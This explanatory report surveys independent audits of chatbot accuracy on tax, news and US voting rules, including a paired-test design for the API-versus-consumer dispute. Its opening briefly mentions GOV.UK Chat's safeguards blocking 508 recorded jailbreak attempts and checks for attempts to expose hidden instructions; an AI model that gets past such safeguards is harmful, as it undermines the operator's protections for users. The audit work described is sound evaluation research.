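The chatbot's safeguards blocked all 508 jailbreak attempts that GDS recorded during the two pilots. According to DSIT's record, however, neither the AI Security Institute nor a separate security check could guarantee that every future attempt would fail.

The 508 attempts aren't evidence about the tax answers. If each attempt was one message, they made up about 2% of the questions in the pilots. The safeguards weren't designed to block the question about a gift to a sister, or the wrong answer to it. According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the check on questions looks for problems such as jailbreaks and attempts to expose hidden instructions. The check on replies looks for content such as personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric, none of which appears in "No capital gains tax is due".

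The check on replies goes somewhat beyond security. On the third inheritance tax attempt, the chatbot told Which? that its answer had not met the content guidelines, partly because it might be unclear or misleading. But neither that blocked answer nor the count of 508 shows how many other possibly misleading answers get through.

The government has nevertheless answered a question about accuracy with security results. In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how effective the chatbot was at "providing accurate information about public services". Baroness Lloyd's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cited user testing and "independent evaluation", then reported that the chatbot had blocked every attempt to get around its safeguards during the October 2025 pilot. The answer gave no accuracy figure, though GDS published the 90% figure a week later.

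## Independent audits of public chatbots

The outside groups that tried GOV.UK Chat asked too few questions to estimate how often it was wrong. Larger audits test well-known chatbots on hundreds or thousands of questions and publish the results whether or not the developers like them. They also compare rival products on the same questions, which a single operator has little reason to do.

Independent auditors can see a chatbot's answers and any sources it cites, but not the system prompt, the logs or the passages that the search returned, so they often can't tell why an answer is wrong. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, tested Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and two OpenAI models on regional elections in Germany. It reported that it had helped make Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German much more reliable, but that barriers to data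 access had "greatly restricted" its work on the other chatbots.

Auditors also don't know how often people ask each question, so they can't weight their results by traffic. Taking questions from broadcasters' audiences or Google's autocomplete suggestions can make them realistic but not representative, so an audit's failure rate applies only to the questions tested.

### The broadcasters' test of news answers

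In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC led the project with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The broadcasters worked in 14 languages and all used the same 30 core questions, chosen from ones that audiences had asked. Some added their own questions, which brought the total number of answers to more than 3,000.

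Journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers to the core questions on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant that the cited source didn't have. They rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Both figures include answers whose only problems were something other than false claims. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, which includes answers with no sources and true claims that the linked page doesn't support. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, appeared in 20% of the answers.

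Gemini also raised the average considerably. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three products. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini gave one of its worst answers, presenting jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as news and linking to a video from a different publisher.

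The testers began each question by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few ordinary users would ask for this, and it may have caused sourcing errors they wouldn't encounter. The graders also worked for organisations with a stake in the result, since the EBU wants publishers to have more control over how chatbots use their content. But the same graders assessed all four products, so these limitations don't explain why Gemini did so much worse than the other three.

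The choice of questions affected the results about as much as the choice of product. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's changing death toll. The figure was 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which has no agreed answer. With more questions like the World Cup one, the overall rate of significant issues would have been much lower.

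The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Among answers that the BBC itself collected and graded, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The second round switched to free versions of the products and included some new questions, so this is only a rough measure of progress. The chatbots also refused to answer fewer questions, down from 3% to 0.5%.

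### The same questions every day

The broadcasters' test took place over a few weeks, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot that got a question wrong would get it right the next day. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from the project. Full Fact explained beforehand that it was setting up the project because no independent body was systematically checking such services in the public interest.

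The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff graded the answers by hand on five criteria:

- Factuality covers whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency covers sources, uncertainty and the separation of fact from opinion.
- Timeliness is whether the answer is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its information may be old.
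- Consistency is whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and to different wordings.
- Civic responsibility covers balance on democratic questions and whether the answer spreads misinformation.

The chatbots were reliable on many of the questions, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule that applied in only one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases a chatbot was plainly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

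Daily repetition is a good way to find such instability. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the fault, while ten weeks of daily tests will almost certainly reveal it. Daily repetition is much less useful for estimating the overall error rate. The 1,540 answers from each chatbot give about as much information as 43 independent ones, according to the design-effect formula with ρ at 0.5. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year.

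### Voting rules in ten American states

Election rules are difficult for chatbots because they differ between states and change between elections. A voter who gets bad advice may not get another chance to vote. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on these rules for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies disinformation and extremism. They chose ten states, partly for recent changes in the law and past controversies. For each state, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, with advice from current and former election officials, and 5 leading questions that contained disputed claims. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search switched on, for a total of 2,400 answers.

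The researchers compiled reference answers from official sources and included the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need. A language model checked the chatbot answers to ordinary questions for possible faults, and seven analysts then graded those answers. In English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in some other way.

De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of the English answers could have meaningfully misled voters, counting only outdated and inaccurate answers. But their grading guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip to the polls, although they also found some omissions less serious than others. The share of answers that could have made someone lose their vote is therefore between 12% and 29%, depending on how many of the incomplete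 answers are included.

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. With 150 questions per model, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for the highest score and 8 for the lowest, so the test separates the top two models from the other four but can't rank the models within either group.

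Comparing models gave the researchers some idea of causes they couldn't observe directly. In Arizona, five of the six models gave an old deadline for voters to fix a signature that officials couldn't verify. The law had changed the deadline from five business days after the election to five calendar days. No model scored above 70% on Arizona's questions, which suggests that current information was hard for all of them to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the better models could evidently find or interpret information that the others couldn't. A developer could test both explanations by checking the pages each search returned.

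Some models left out facts that they could supply when asked directly. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits from an identity document on the ballot, but in 2026 officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When asked about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of their 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 mentioned the digits and only 4 explained the signature check. A test with only narrow questions would have missed most of these omissions, because a narrow question indicates which detail matters.

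In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%. Nearly two-thirds of the drop came from incomplete answers, even though the Spanish replies were about as long as the English ones. GPT-5.5 lost 7 points, while Muse Spark fell to 38%. An operator whose customers use several languages can't assume that English test results apply to the other languages.

The language gap almost disappeared for the leading questions. The models refuted the disputed claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in only 11 of 600. They were better at rejecting well-known falsehoods about elections than at giving voters all the information they need to cast a ballot. The researchers think this is because journalists have covered the famous claims thoroughly. Five of the six models failed to refute the claim on a less clear-cut subject, the collection of other people's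 ballots in North Carolina. A language model graded all these replies, and people checked only 5% of them, so small differences between models are uncertain.

### A larger test before the midterms

In October 2026 a second American non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, published results from a much larger set of answers. According to its *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), the consultancy Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers from seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races for Congress and state governorships.

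Most of the 151,872 answers concerned candidates and likely winners. The figures on voting rules come from an October sample, in which 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. The non-profit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The full total doesn't show how precise those three rates are, because they come from the October sample, and the announcement doesn't give that sample's size. It also doesn't describe the graders.

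These products also did worse in Spanish. They refused, returned an error message or gave no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the links to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

### The dispute over developer interfaces

Anthropic and OpenAI have both objected that tests run through a developer interface (API) may not reflect the products the public uses. NPR reported in November 2026 that part of the voting test for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had used Anthropic's API. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had got similar results on the web.

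Companies have objected that testers used a different model from the one offered to the public. After a test of election answers in 2024, Meta told CBS News that the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers. Meta said that when it put the same questions to its consumer chatbot, most replies directed users to information from state election authorities.

The objection has some merit because developers do treat elections differently in their consumer products. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes how, in 2024, the free version of Gemini consistently told people to use Google Search for voting information. A tester who didn't use that version might have recorded false answers that no Gemini user would have received. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced that voting information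 from the non-profit Democracy Works had become available in ChatGPT across the United States. ISD had collected its answers in June, using an API for every model except Meta's. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that the consumer products may have election safeguards that their test didn't reach.

But a difference between the two routes doesn't show which gives better answers. When Wang and colleagues compared them on standard test questions, the models scored 3.4 points higher on average through the API, so consumer products may sometimes be worse than an API test suggests. That comparison didn't include web search or election questions, so it doesn't show which route is better here either. API results matter regardless, because other companies build public chatbots on those interfaces and may not add any election safeguards.

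A paired test could settle the dispute. The testers would put the same questions through both routes on the same days, in fresh chats, with the same location and search settings. Graders wouldn't know which route had produced each answer. Suppose the testers ask 200 questions and get these results:

| | Right on the web | Wrong on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Right through the API | 128 | 12 |
| Wrong through the API | 28 | 32 |

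The error rate is 30% through the API and 22% on the web. The 8-point difference comes entirely from the 40 questions on which the two routes gave different results. Its margin of error is about 6 points, so the API test would have overstated the consumer product's error rate by between about 2 and 14 points. Anthropic's objection would be right, but the consumer product would still answer about one in five questions incorrectly.

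Showing that two routes are comparable takes more questions than showing that they differ. If each route had been wrong on 20 of the 200 questions that the other got right, the measured difference would be zero, but the true difference could still be as large as 6 points in either direction. The testers should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter. If the routes disagreed at the same rate, they would need a little over 300 questions to rule out a gap of 5 points. They should also repeat some questions within each route, since a chatbot can contradict itself from one chat to the next even when the interface stays the same.

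Publishing the paired answers would let both sides check the grading. Outsiders can't determine which safeguards were active during the disputed requests or how many of the public's election questions those safeguards affect, but the developer could establish both from its logs.

### How the definition of failure changes the headline

In a May 2026 study, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, health care and other news subjects. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, so more than half failed without containing one.

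The other audits also produced both broad and narrow figures from the same answers:

| Audit | Broadest figure | Narrower figures |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, elections | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% had a factual error |
| EBU, news | 81% had some issue | 45% had a significant issue; 20% had a significant accuracy issue |
| ISD, voting rules in English | 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 12% were outdated or inaccurate |
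| Innovating for the Public Good, voting rules | 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% could mislead a voter |

ISD's 29% looks worse than the 13.9% in the other voting test mostly because of the grading rule. If ISD's incomplete answers are left out, its figure falls to 12%, close to the other audit's. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the two audits tested different products with different questions.

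A headline can also misstate what was counted. Product.ai's figure of 86% was the share of questions that produced a repeatable factual conflict, but some reports called it the share of answers that were wrong. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose testers ask 100 questions ten times each, and 86 of the questions produce a conflicting answer in two of the ten tries. Only 172 of the 1,000 answers, or 17%, would contain a conflict. Saturn's figure of 57% included incomplete answers, so it is comparable to ISD's 29% but not to a count of false statements. Product.ai and Saturn both have a commercial interest in the subject, which doesn't make their figures wrong but is a good reason to read the questions and grading rules before repeating them.

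Findings about sources also depend on what each audit counts. In ISD's test, 60% of the citations in answers to ordinary questions were to government sources. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI answers and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website. These findings can both be true because ISD counted links while States United counted answers, and many government pages aren't a state's election website.

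### What people learn from chatbots

None of these audits measured what people believed after reading the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this in trials reported in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first surveyed 2,499 British adults after the 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice, and 87% of those users considered it accurate.

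In the main trial, 1,147 people rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the others used a search engine. People came to believe true statements more and false ones less on the topics they had researched, and the improvement was almost the same for both groups. The chatbot users also finished slightly sooner. In further trials with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support users' existing beliefs made no measurable difference.

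The trial is good evidence that chatbots helped people learn, but weaker evidence that they helped as much as a search engine did. The estimated difference between the two was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible, so the trial didn't rule out a difference large enough to matter by their own standard. For comparison, the overall benefit of researching a topic was 0.26 on the same scale.

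This is compatible with high error counts, partly because an audit can fail a whole answer for one bad claim. Suppose five answers contain four claims each, and two of the 20 claims are false and in different answers. An auditor would fail 40% of the answers even though 90% of the claims were true, and a reader could easily finish better informed. Many of the faults the EBU counted, such as a link to the wrong page, might not change a reader's beliefs. Search engines also lead people to false and outdated pages, so a chatbot can make many mistakes and still do as well as a search engine.

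The trials also used subjects on which a lot of reliable information exists, whereas ISD tested recently changed rules in individual states, where an old page can easily produce a wrong answer. The trial researchers measured belief only in statements they had written beforehand. If a chatbot had invented a registration deadline, the person might have believed it without any effect on the score.

An average gain in knowledge also doesn't help a voter who misses a deadline. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* notes that the trials covered one country, a handful of models and short sessions, and that later models may behave differently. A closer test of the harm described in the election audits would ask people to use either a chatbot or a search engine to find out how to vote in their state, then check whether their planned steps would get their ballots counted.
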